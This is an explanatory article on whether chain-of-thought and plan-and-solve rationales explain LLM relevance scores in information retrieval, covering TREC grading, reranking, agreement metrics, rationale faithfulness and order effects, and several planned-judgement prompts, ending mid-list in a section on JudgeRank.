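# Chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting as explanations of LLM relevance scores

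## Relevance scores, and what it means to explain one

In information retrieval, a relevance score is a number or label that rates how well a piece of text meets the need behind a query. People used to assign these scores by hand. Researchers and search engines now get many of them from large language models (LLMs), often with a written reason, or rationale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives the score. Plan-and-solve prompting has it first write a plan of subtasks, then carry out the plan to reach the score. Whether this text explains the score depends on what the score measures, how it was obtained from the model, and what counts as an explanation.

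### Queries, passages and grades

A query is what someone types into a search system. A passage is a short text, often about a paragraph long, that the system might return. For example, someone might type "can I freeze cooked rice", and the system might find a passage that reads, in full, "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in a refrigerator." The passage is about storing cooked rice, but after reading it the person still doesn't know whether cooked rice can be frozen.

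The most common scale for grading relevance comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. The *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) defines four grades. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query. A 1, "related", means the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it, as with the rice passage. A 2 means it has some answer, which may be unclear or hidden among other material, and a 3 means it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

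Human assessors grade the relevance of query-passage pairs, and researchers use these grades, called human relevance labels or qrels, as the reference for judging models. Most of these labels are low. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,158 of the 9,260 labels in the 2019 collection are 0 and only 697 are 3.

A relevance score means little without the definitions of its grades. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a definition of grade 3 for the 2024 retrieval track that accepts a partial answer, whereas the 2019 definition required the exact answer. The scale itself changed in 2025. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe grades from 0 to 4 based on how many parts of a long query a passage covers, where a 2 means one part and a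 4 means four or more.

Human labels can also be wrong. In one example from the *UMBRELA* paper, the query was about the daily life of Thai people, and assessors gave a high grade to a passage describing the stripes of the Thai flag. The LLM graded the passage lower, and the researchers agreed with the LLM.

### Two uses for one score

Running an LLM over millions of passages for every query would be too slow. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution. A fast first search retrieves a short list, 100 passages in the paper's experiments, and a second model, the reranker, reorders it by relevance. The reranker's scores determine what the searcher sees first.

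The other use is to replace or supplement human assessors. Researchers need relevance labels to compare search systems, but people produce them slowly. At TREC 2025, NIST's assessors judged 22 of the 105 queries in the retrieval task. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts an LLM to assign the TREC grades, is meant to fill such gaps.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, argue that reranking passages and labelling their relevance are fundamentally the same task, predicting relevance. They used eight existing rerankers as assessors and found that they matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. This is decent evidence that findings about one use bear on the other. But the same error can affect the two uses differently. If a model rates every passage one grade too high, every label is wrong but the search ranking doesn't change.

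### Getting a number out of a model

The obvious way to get a relevance score from an LLM is to prompt it for one. The UMBRELA prompt describes the four grades and includes an instruction to answer with an integer, which a program then reads from the model's reply.

The second method ignores what the model writes and looks at what it was about to write. Before producing each token (a word or a fragment of one), an LLM computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Many rerankers learn in training to answer "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for an irrelevant one. To score a passage, the system takes only those two logits and applies a softmax, a function that turns raw numbers into shares that add up to 1:

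R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

Suppose the rice passage gets a logit of 1.0 for "true" and 2.0 for "false". Then R is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or about 0.27. Only the gap between the logits matters, so equal logits give 0.5 whatever their size. Some rerankers write a reasoning trace first, and the same formula then applies to the logits that follow it.

A written grade is coarse. With 100 passages and four grades, at least 25 passages must share a grade, and something else has to break the ties. The softmax gives a much finer order, but it requires access to the logits. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* that the method does not suit models that return only generated text, such as GPT-4.

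A model's probability may also be a poor measure of how far to trust it. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that each of four small open models put on the label it chose. On the 2019 TREC passages, Qwen-3-8B's probability averaged 0.977 when it rightly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it wrongly did so.

The choice of method also affects what a rationale would have to explain. "Related, but no answer" reasonably explains a score of 1, but it is much less clear what sentence would explain a score of 0.27 rather than 0.35.

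### One passage, two passages, or a list

So far the model has judged one passage at a time, which researchers call pointwise judging. In pairwise judging it receives two passages and picks the more relevant one, and in listwise judging it receives a whole list and returns it in order of relevance.

Pointwise judging takes only one call per passage, but the model never compares passages. Pairwise judging has the model compare them directly, but it needs far more calls. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 passages, though sorting methods need fewer comparisons. The answer can also depend on which passage comes first. When Yu and colleagues showed their four models the same two passages in both orders, the models gave contradictory answers for between 24% and 45% of pairs. Listwise judging needs fewer calls, but long lists exceed the model's input limit, so the reranker has to process them in overlapping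 windows. Abdallah and colleagues add that it is the most sensitive of these methods to passage order, and that its output sometimes omits passages.

A pointwise rationale has to explain why the rice passage was scored 1, while a pairwise rationale has to explain why it was judged less relevant than another passage. Checking the pairwise rationale therefore requires reading both passages.

### Measuring agreement with people

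The standard measure for rerankers is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Each passage contributes its human grade divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, so first place counts in full, second place at 63% and third at half. nDCG@10 is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order.

Suppose a reranker returns three passages whose human grades, from the top, are 1, 3 and 0. It has put the rice passage above one that answers the question. The sum is 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 2.89. The ideal order, 3, 1, 0, gives 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.63. The ratio is 0.80, or 80 on the scale from 0 to 100 that many papers use. This calculation uses the grades themselves as gains, but some software uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which penalizes the misplaced 3 more and gives 0.71 for the same list.

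Comparisons of assessors mostly use two other statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how often two assessors give the same label beyond what chance would produce, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of items they put in the same order against the pairs they put in opposite orders, and runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

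Kappa and tau can give very different impressions of the same model. With GPT-4o as the assessor, *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay and colleagues) reports a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades, across five years of TREC data. Yet the tau between search system rankings based on the model's labels and those based on human labels was 0.87 to 0.94. Mistakes about single passages largely cancel out when a system's result is averaged over dozens of queries. They cancel out less when the systems being compared perform similarly. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 for the 20 best systems.

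Newer models still often disagree with human grades. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.41 and 0.39 for gpt-oss-120b on the 2019 and 2020 data, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.36 and 0.35. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of the same models with UMBRELA's prompt held fixed. On the 2019 data, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human grade exactly 46.7% of the time, slightly less often than version 3.6. Exact matches fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini.

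Agreement on single labels is the most relevant figure for explanations, because each rationale is about one passage. Quite often, the rationale will be for a grade that the human assessor did not give.

### Plausible, correct, faithful

Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) argue in *TRUE* for asking for a rationale because labels from a single prompt are hard to verify without a reason that someone can trace. That is fair, but tracing a reason can mean more than one thing.

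Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Relevance scoring needs a third property, correctness about the passage, because a rationale usually makes claims that readers can check against the text. Some researchers call this "faithful" too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input from faithfulness to the model's own decision-making, and notes that many people confuse the two. A rationale can describe the passage correctly without reflecting how the model reached its score.

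The rice passage shows how a rationale can have one property and lack another. The rationales and the causes of the scores in the table below are invented.

| Rationale and score | What in fact produced the score | Plausible | Correct about the passage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The passage recommends freezing cooked rice in portions." Score 3 | The words "cooked rice" occur in both query and passage | Yes | No | No |
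| "The passage contains the word 'days'." Score 1 | The words "cooked rice" occur in both query and passage | No | Yes | No |
| "A refrigerator is a freezer, so the passage answers the query." Score 3 | The model treated the two appliances as the same thing | No | No | Yes |
| "The passage covers refrigeration and leaves out freezing." Score 1 | The passage is very short | Yes | Yes | No |

The first rationale is plausible only to someone who has not read the passage, and most search engine users have not. The last rationale gives a true reason for a correct grade and will satisfy a careful reader who checks it against the passage, but it still does not give the cause of the score.

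A passage's length may affect its relevance score. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu and colleagues had another LLM shorten passages while keeping their meaning, and all four models they tested tended to give the shorter versions lower grades. An LLM also checked that the meaning was preserved, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. If length does affect the score, a rationale that covers only content leaves out part of the cause.

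A full description of what caused a relevance score would have to cover the computation inside the network. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) studied that computation in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* They ran a model on a query with a relevant passage, for which the right answer was "yes", and again with an irrelevant one. Then they copied the internal activity of one component from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved back towards "yes". They found that early layers gather information from the query and passage, middle layers combine it with the instruction, and a few components in later layers produce the answer in the required form. Rationales in English don't describe these steps, and they don't need to. It is more reasonable to require that the features a rationale names be the ones that made the difference to the score. Jacovi and Goldberg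 expect any explanation to lose some detail, so they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

They are stricter about how to establish faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system worked.

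The same argument limits what a comparison with human reasons can show. Saha and colleagues ask LLMs to mark the relevant parts of a document and compare the result with what human assessors marked, which they describe as checking whether the models are "right for the right reasons". This is a good test of whether a model can find the relevant text. It cannot show whether the model used that text to choose its label, since the model could have chosen the label some other way and then marked the right sentence when asked.

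Rationales may be better at convincing readers than at reporting how a model reached its score. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards answers people like, may work against faithful explanations, though this is a conjecture. The difficulty of measuring faithfulness is better established. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

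### Two kinds of hallucinated judgement

A hallucinated judgement is a score, or a reason for a score, that the passage does not support. A 3 for the rice passage is an unsupported score, even if the model correctly notes that the passage gives a storage time. A model can also give the correct grade of 1 after stating an unsupported reason, such as "The passage recommends freezing."

Unsupported scores seem to be common, at least in small models. Yu and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for overrating. The models graded between 45% and 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Assessors make mistakes too, so not every higher grade is a hallucination. Most of the overratings were also mild. The models often called an irrelevant passage marginally or moderately relevant, but rarely gave it the top grade.

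Unsupported reasons are harder to count because kappa, tau and nDCG use only the scores. They don't penalize a model that correctly gives the rice passage a 1 but invents advice about freezing in its rationale. Someone has to compare the rationale with the passage to find the invented advice.

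## How chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompts work

Researchers first prompted language models to write out their reasoning because it helped the models solve more arithmetic problems, not to explain their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that the steps could suggest how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully describing the underlying computation remained an open question.

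### From worked examples to a single sentence

A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the real question. These examples usually contain only questions and answers, but Wei and colleagues added the steps in between. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large model writes similar steps for the new question before answering it, without additional training.

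On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problem. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with the method, writing fluent steps that made no sense. On single-step problems, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

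The same researchers used LaMDA, another Google model, to test why the method worked. It solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with standard examples and 14.3% with chain-of-thought examples. When a row of dots replaced the reasoning in the examples, it solved 6.4%, so writing more text was not enough to improve the result. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%, so the reasoning helped on these problems only when it came before the answer.

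Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them. They warned that this was probably because the right number is hard to reach by chance. A model that picks from a few options can much more easily be right for a bad reason. A relevance label is one of four grades, so a correct label is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was sound.

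In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then called the model again with that reasoning and an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It did not help with commonsense questions, and accuracy on one set of these, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

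Grading the rice passage takes careful reading and perhaps one inference, so it is more like answering a commonsense question than solving a multi-step arithmetic problem. The arithmetic results are therefore a poor guide to how much these prompts would improve relevance scoring.

### Planning before solving

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) began by examining the mistakes a model still made with the step-by-step prompt. They tested a later version of GPT-3 on 100 GSM8K problems, and it got 46 wrong. They attributed 7 of the failures to faulty calculation, 12 to a missing step and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

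Plan-and-solve prompting is meant to keep the model from skipping steps. The basic prompt replaces Kojima's sentence with two. The first is "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem," and the second is an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. An extended version, PS+, adds instructions to extract the relevant variables and their values, work out intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and common sense. In both versions, the model writes the plan and the solution in one reply, and a second call extracts the answer.

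| Prompt | Wrong answers out of 100 | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan-and-solve | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| PS+ | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

Average accuracy over six sets of arithmetic problems was 70.4% with the step-by-step prompt, 72.9% with plan-and-solve and 76.7% with PS+. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which needs hand-written examples, reached 77.6%. PS+ also beat the step-by-step prompt outside arithmetic, scoring 71.9% against 65.2% on CommonsenseQA, 65.4% against 63.8% on yes/no questions that need several facts, and 75.2% against 64.8% on joining the last letters of people's names.

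The planning itself seems to matter. A prompt with instructions to extract the variables and then solve the problem, but not to make a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K, compared with 56.4% for the plain step-by-step prompt. Wang and colleagues also checked 100 outputs from a prompt that did request a plan and found one in 90 of them.

But planning barely reduced misunderstandings, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters for relevance scoring, which involves little arithmetic and a lot of reading. A plan might lead a model to check whether the rice passage mentions freezing, but it is less likely to help a model that mistakes a refrigerator for a freezer.

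### Models that reason unprompted

GPT-3 tended to answer immediately unless a prompt told it to reason first. Developers now train many models to write a reasoning trace before the visible answer without a special prompt. Most of these models have a setting that turns the trace off, but the reasoning then often moves into the answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the thinking mode off or at its minimum. On open-ended maths problems, 99.7% of the responses still contained explicit reasoning, although nobody had asked for it.

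Such models already reason step by step without the prompt "Let's think step by step." It now takes effort to get them to score directly, which means giving a score without writing out any reasoning first.

### Which comes first, the rationale or the score

Let x stand for everything in the prompt: the query, the passage, the definitions of the grades and the instructions. Let r be the rationale and s the score. Nearly all LLMs write from left to right, and each token depends on x and on the tokens already written. That gives two procedures:

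- **Rationale-first:** draw r from p(r | x), then draw s from p(s | x, r).
- **Score-first:** draw s from p(s | x), then draw r from p(r | x, s).

The expression p(s | x, r) is the probability of each score given the prompt and the rationale. For the query "can I freeze cooked rice" and the passage about refrigeration, the replies might look like this:

| Order | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rationale-first | "The passage says how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. It does not mention freezing. Score: 1" |
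| Score-first | "Score: 1. The passage says how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. It does not mention freezing." |

In the score-first reply, the model wrote the sentence about freezing after the 1, so the sentence cannot have caused the score. The sentence could still be faithful, since the network may have detected the missing information while processing the passage and then reported it. It could also be a justification that the model generated to fit the score.

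In the rationale-first reply, the rationale came before the score, so it could have affected the score. But x also contained the whole passage, so the model may have based the score on that alone. If the model would have given a 1 whatever the rationale said, then p(s | x, r) is the same for every r and the rationale had no effect on the score.

The order of the score and rationale can also change the score. Suppose a model asked for the score first gives the rice passage a 1 with probability 0.60 and otherwise a 2. When asked for the rationale first, it notes with probability 0.80 that the passage doesn't mention freezing, and then gives a 1 with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it writes that the passage gives storage advice for cooked rice, and then gives a 1 with probability 0.30. Asking for the rationale first therefore raises the overall probability of a 1 from 0.60 to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20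 × 0.30 = 0.82.

Because the two procedures prompt the LLM with different instructions, nothing guarantees that the resulting distributions agree. If both procedures drew on a single joint distribution of rationales and scores, they would have to give the same overall probability.

### Experiments on order

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared direct scoring with asking for an explanation before or after the rating. They had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries and chatbot replies, then measured the correlation with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. For summary coherence, the correlation was 0.34 with the score only, 0.56 with the rating followed by an explanation, and 0.64 with an analysis followed by the rating. Analysis-first had the higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities they tested,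 though they did not consider either order significantly better. The exception was a summary's relevance to its source article, where the correlation was 0.51 with the rating first and 0.44 with the analysis first. Of the eight qualities, this is the closest to relevance scoring, but it involves no query.

Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation after the rating can improve ratings because the instruction to explain, which is part of x, makes the model favour ratings that are easy to explain. They also found that the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.46 when they dropped the words "score only" and simply asked how coherent the summary was, even though the model still mostly replied with a bare number. Better ratings under a prompt that requests a rationale therefore don't prove that the rationale helped, since the prompt's wording alone can improve them.

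Chiang and Lee also tested a method closer to planning, taken from the earlier G-Eval. An LLM writes a list of evaluation steps, which then goes into the prompt for a model that returns only a score. The steps improved ratings on three of the four summary qualities, worsened them on the fourth, fluency, and did not significantly improve ratings of chatbot replies. Chiang and Lee observe that the steps often merely paraphrased the rating criteria.

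Order had clearer effects in two studies of dialogue ratings. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that writing the analysis before the rating did better on 85% of the metrics, and that ratings given first did not always match the reasons that followed. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4's average score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, even though the reasons were similar. The experiment did not test which order gave more accurate scores.

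Newer comparisons don't consistently favour having the model reason before it scores. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen models rate chat sessions from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of human experts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement.

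| Model | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

All three models performed worst when they reasoned before scoring. Qwen3-Max did best when it gave the reason after the score, so its results don't confirm Sun and colleagues' claim that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps.

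The experiment is also a narrow test of reasoning. The prompts limited the rationale to one sentence, and even the score-first prompt included an instruction to formulate a rationale before assigning a score, so only the order of the output differed. The large drop in Qwen2.5-14B's alpha probably overstates how much its scoring worsened. Its correlation with the experts fell much less, from 0.577 with the score first to 0.476 with the reason first, which suggests that many of its scores were too high or too low overall but still in roughly the right order.

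The order of justification and verdict made little difference in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), where models judged whether claims were true. Putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. The third model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. Its verdict was settled in the first few steps, well before the justification was complete, even when the justification appeared first in the text.

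Direct verdicts may also be less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that LLM judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

The most recent comparison, Thieffry and Martinc's *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), separates prompted rationales from the reasoning that models learn in training. Open models assigned texts to reading levels, such as school grades. In two models trained to reason, turning the reasoning on raised the rank correlation with human labels by 0.136 on average. In two models without such training, asking for a written analysis before the score raised it by only 0.006. Having a model analyse the text in one call and score it in a second, which resembles Kojima's procedure, lowered it by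 0.004.

The first two comparisons used different models, which may explain some of the contrast. The two small changes are also well within the noise. When Thieffry and Martinc ran one reasoning configuration twice on the same texts, with different hardware and context lengths, the correlation changed by 0.049. Still, their results suggest that a 2022-style prompt is a weak substitute for training, at least on this kind of rating task.

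### Reasoning that the user does not see

A reasoning model also writes a trace t before the visible answer, and both the rationale r and the score s depend on it. When the rationale comes before the score, the model draws t from p(t | x), then r from p(r | x, t), and finally s from p(s | x, t, r). The trace may already contain the score. If it ends with "so the grade is 1", the rationale comes after the decision, even though the user sees it before the score.

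Readers can therefore infer less from the order of the score and rationale in the visible answer. A rationale written after the score still cannot have caused it, but the trace may have. A rationale written before the score may briefly summarize the trace, or may omit what mattered, such as a remark that the rice passage is too short.

Users often cannot check this because some providers withhold the trace and others show only a summary. The summary is also generated and can leave out the same remark.

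Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off completely. Thieffry and Martinc left out direct scoring for gpt-oss-20b because its lowest reasoning setting reduces the reasoning without removing it. They describe this as a property of gpt-oss in general, so it should also hold for gpt-oss-120b, which researchers have used to label TREC passages.

Telling a model to give its final answer without any reasoning suppresses visible reasoning more on some tasks than on others. When Lei and colleagues gave their models this instruction, the share of responses with visible reasoning fell from 5% to 0.1% on yes/no questions and from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended maths problems it fell only to 62%, and accuracy dropped by about 15 percentage points. GPT-5.5 classified the responses by whether they contained reasoning, and its labels matched those of human annotators on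 98.8% of a sample.

The form of the answer accounts for part of this pattern. Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in different forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its responses when the question was multiple choice, but in only 37% when it had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. They did not test relevance scoring, but picking one of four grades resembles multiple choice, and answering "true" or "false" resembles judging a proposed answer. If the pattern carries over, a strict instruction would remove most visible reasoning from direct scoring, though not all of it. Researchers who compare direct scoring with chain-of-thought prompting therefore need to check what the model wrote in each condition.

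Some systems avoid the problem by making the model answer immediately, but this can change its answer. Lei and colleagues began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. With this opening, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions across four models was 59.9%, compared with 77.7% with thinking off. In some replies, the model answered, reasoned, and then gave a different answer.

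Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found a similar problem in judges that pick the better of two responses. A common shortcut is to read the verdict from the logits of the first token. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict at the first token on those pairs returned whichever response came first in the prompt. Even judges that did begin with a verdict sometimes reasoned their way to the other response, on up to 5.5% of pairs, so the shortcut recorded a verdict that the model later reversed.

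## Prompts that plan a relevance judgement

In *Re-Ranking Step by Step*, Nouriinanloo and Lamothe (2024) combined chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting in one prompt for scoring relevance. They used the scores to discard irrelevant passages before reranking. Other prompts that plan a relevance judgement differ from theirs mainly in who writes the plan and how much of the reasoning the model writes down.

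### A filter that gives its reasons

Nouriinanloo's (2024) master's thesis on the same study, *Improving Information Retrieval and Recommender Systems with Contextual Data and Re-Ranking*, gives the full prompt. The model receives a query and several lettered passages. The instructions are to understand the query and passages first, then quantify each passage's relevance from 0 to 1. The last instruction is "Give the rationale before answering."

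The researchers wrote the plan in this prompt, whereas the model wrote its own in the original plan-and-solve prompt. The first step, understanding the text, produces no written output, and the rationale is the only visible reasoning.

The prompt is one stage in a longer process:

1. BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, retrieves 100 passages for each query.
2. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model with 46.7 billion parameters, scores the passages in batches of five.
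3. A program discards every passage that scores below a threshold.
4. The same model reranks the remaining passages listwise, ten at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up five places at each step.

If the model scores the rice passage 0.4, the passage goes on to the reranker with a threshold of 0.3 but is dropped with a threshold of 0.6. Nobody sees the rationale for a dropped passage, and the reranker doesn't receive the rationale for one that is kept. Nouriinanloo calls the scoring pointwise, but each passage shares a prompt with up to four others, so its score may depend on what those others are.

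To choose the threshold, Nouriinanloo and Lamothe compared the filter's decisions with human relevance labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of kept passages that people labelled relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that the filter kept):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a filter keeps 40 passages, including 20 of the 25 relevant ones, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.62. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

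They tested the filter on the 2019 and 2020 TREC data and on four test sets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tasks from different fields. The best threshold was 0.6 for TREC 2019, 0.7 for TREC 2020 and 0.3 for the BEIR sets. The table gives nDCG@10.

| Test set | BM25 alone | Reranked, no filter | Reranked, filter at 0.3 | Reranked, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 50.6 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
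| TREC 2020 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Covid (scientific articles) | 59.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Touche (arguments) | 44.2 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Signal (tweets about news) | 33.1 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| News (related articles) | 39.5 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |

The filter improved the ranking on all six sets, by an average of 7.2 points with the best thresholds and 6.4 points with a threshold of 0.3 on every set. The gains were large on the TREC and Covid data and small on Touche, where BM25 alone did better. With the filter, Mixtral beat a GPT-4 listwise reranker on Touche and Signal, but GPT-4 did better on the other four.

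The results at the best thresholds look somewhat better than they should, because the labels used to choose the thresholds came from the same test sets. Nouriinanloo and Lamothe say that 8% of the labels are enough to find a good threshold. In the thesis, Nouriinanloo acknowledges that the method relied on the complete label files, and reports only the results at a threshold of 0.3. Nouriinanloo also tried choosing the threshold from as few as 20 labels. F1 was oddly higher with 20 labels (0.921) than with all of them (0.861), so it is hard to conclude much from the experiment.

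The filter also uses more model calls than it saves. Scoring 100 passages in batches of five takes 20 calls, each with a written rationale. Reranking all 100 takes 19 calls, so a filter that left only ten passages would save 18.

### What the filtering gain leaves open

The experiment compares reranking with and without a filter, so it shows a gain from filtering but not whether the plan or the rationale helped. A prompt that requested only a score might have filtered the passages just as well, but Nouriinanloo and Lamothe report no such comparison. They say manual analysis of several prompts led them to believe this one gave more accurate scores, but they give no figures for the prompts they rejected. They also didn't measure the quality of the rationales, so the study can't show whether the rationales were correct about the passages or faithful to how the model produced its scores.

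The thesis doesn't fill these gaps, but it includes a separate experiment in which the same model judged relevance without writing a rationale. Mixtral assigned each of BM25's top 100 passages to one of four categories, from "Not Relevant" to "Perfectly Relevant", and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The instructions limited the reply to these two items.

| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Touche |
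|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and rationale, filter at 0.3, then listwise reranking | 69.4 | 64.4 | 43.9 |
| Category and confidence only | 69.3 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Category only | 64.0 | 59.8 | 34.8 |

This comparison shows that Mixtral could rank the TREC passages about as well without writing reasons, although it was not controlled, because the simpler prompts ranked the passages directly, with no filter and no listwise reranking. The result was also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. When Nouriinanloo raised it from 0 to 0.7, nDCG@10 with the category-and-confidence prompt fell from 69.3 to 60.7 on the 2019 data, a drop about as large as the gain from filtering.

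### Criteria written by the model

*BIRCO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares direct scoring with scoring based on a plan the model writes. Its tasks have paragraph-long queries, such as a patient's case report or a reader's description of a half-remembered book. A relevant passage has to meet several conditions at once, so planning should help more here than with a simple query like "can I freeze cooked rice".

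They tried three ways of getting a score from 0 to 10:

- **Direct scoring:** the model gives a score without any reasoning.
- **Criteria, then score:** the model writes a set of decision criteria for the query, then works through them for each passage before giving a score.
- **Subtasks:** the model scores the passage on each subtask separately, and the average is the final score.

GPT-4 had the following nDCG@10 on the five tasks:

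| Task | Direct scoring | Criteria, then score | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find papers for a research question | 79.9 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Find the counterargument to an argument | 53.2 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| Identify a half-remembered book | 83.3 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Find clinical trials for a patient | 43.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 |
| Find the quotation missing from an essay | 56.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 |
| Average | 63.4 | 59.6 | 65.0 |

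Working through criteria lowered the average for all five models in the study. Llama-2-70B's average fell from 45.1 to 40.6, and subtasks lowered it further, to 38.2. GPT-4's small overall gain from subtasks came entirely from the counterargument task. Without that task, GPT-4 would average 63.5 with subtasks and about 66 with direct scoring.

The counterargument task is unusual because the right passage opposes the query. Explicit criteria may have kept GPT-4 from giving high scores to passages that merely resembled the query.

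Wang and colleagues examined the criteria prompt's errors and found that poor criteria for a query typically led to poor results. The model wrote one set of criteria per query and applied it to every candidate passage, so a bad set could spoil the whole ranking. For the rice query, a model might require that a passage discuss cooked rice and give storage advice. The refrigerator passage meets both criteria without answering the question, but it would fail a criterion about freezing.

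Someone who knows what the searcher wants can easily spot the missing criterion without reading any passages. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may well write better criteria.

### Two analyses and a one-word verdict

Niu, Joty and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeRank*, split the judgement into three prompts:

1. **Query analysis.** The model identifies the core problem in the query. It does this once per query.
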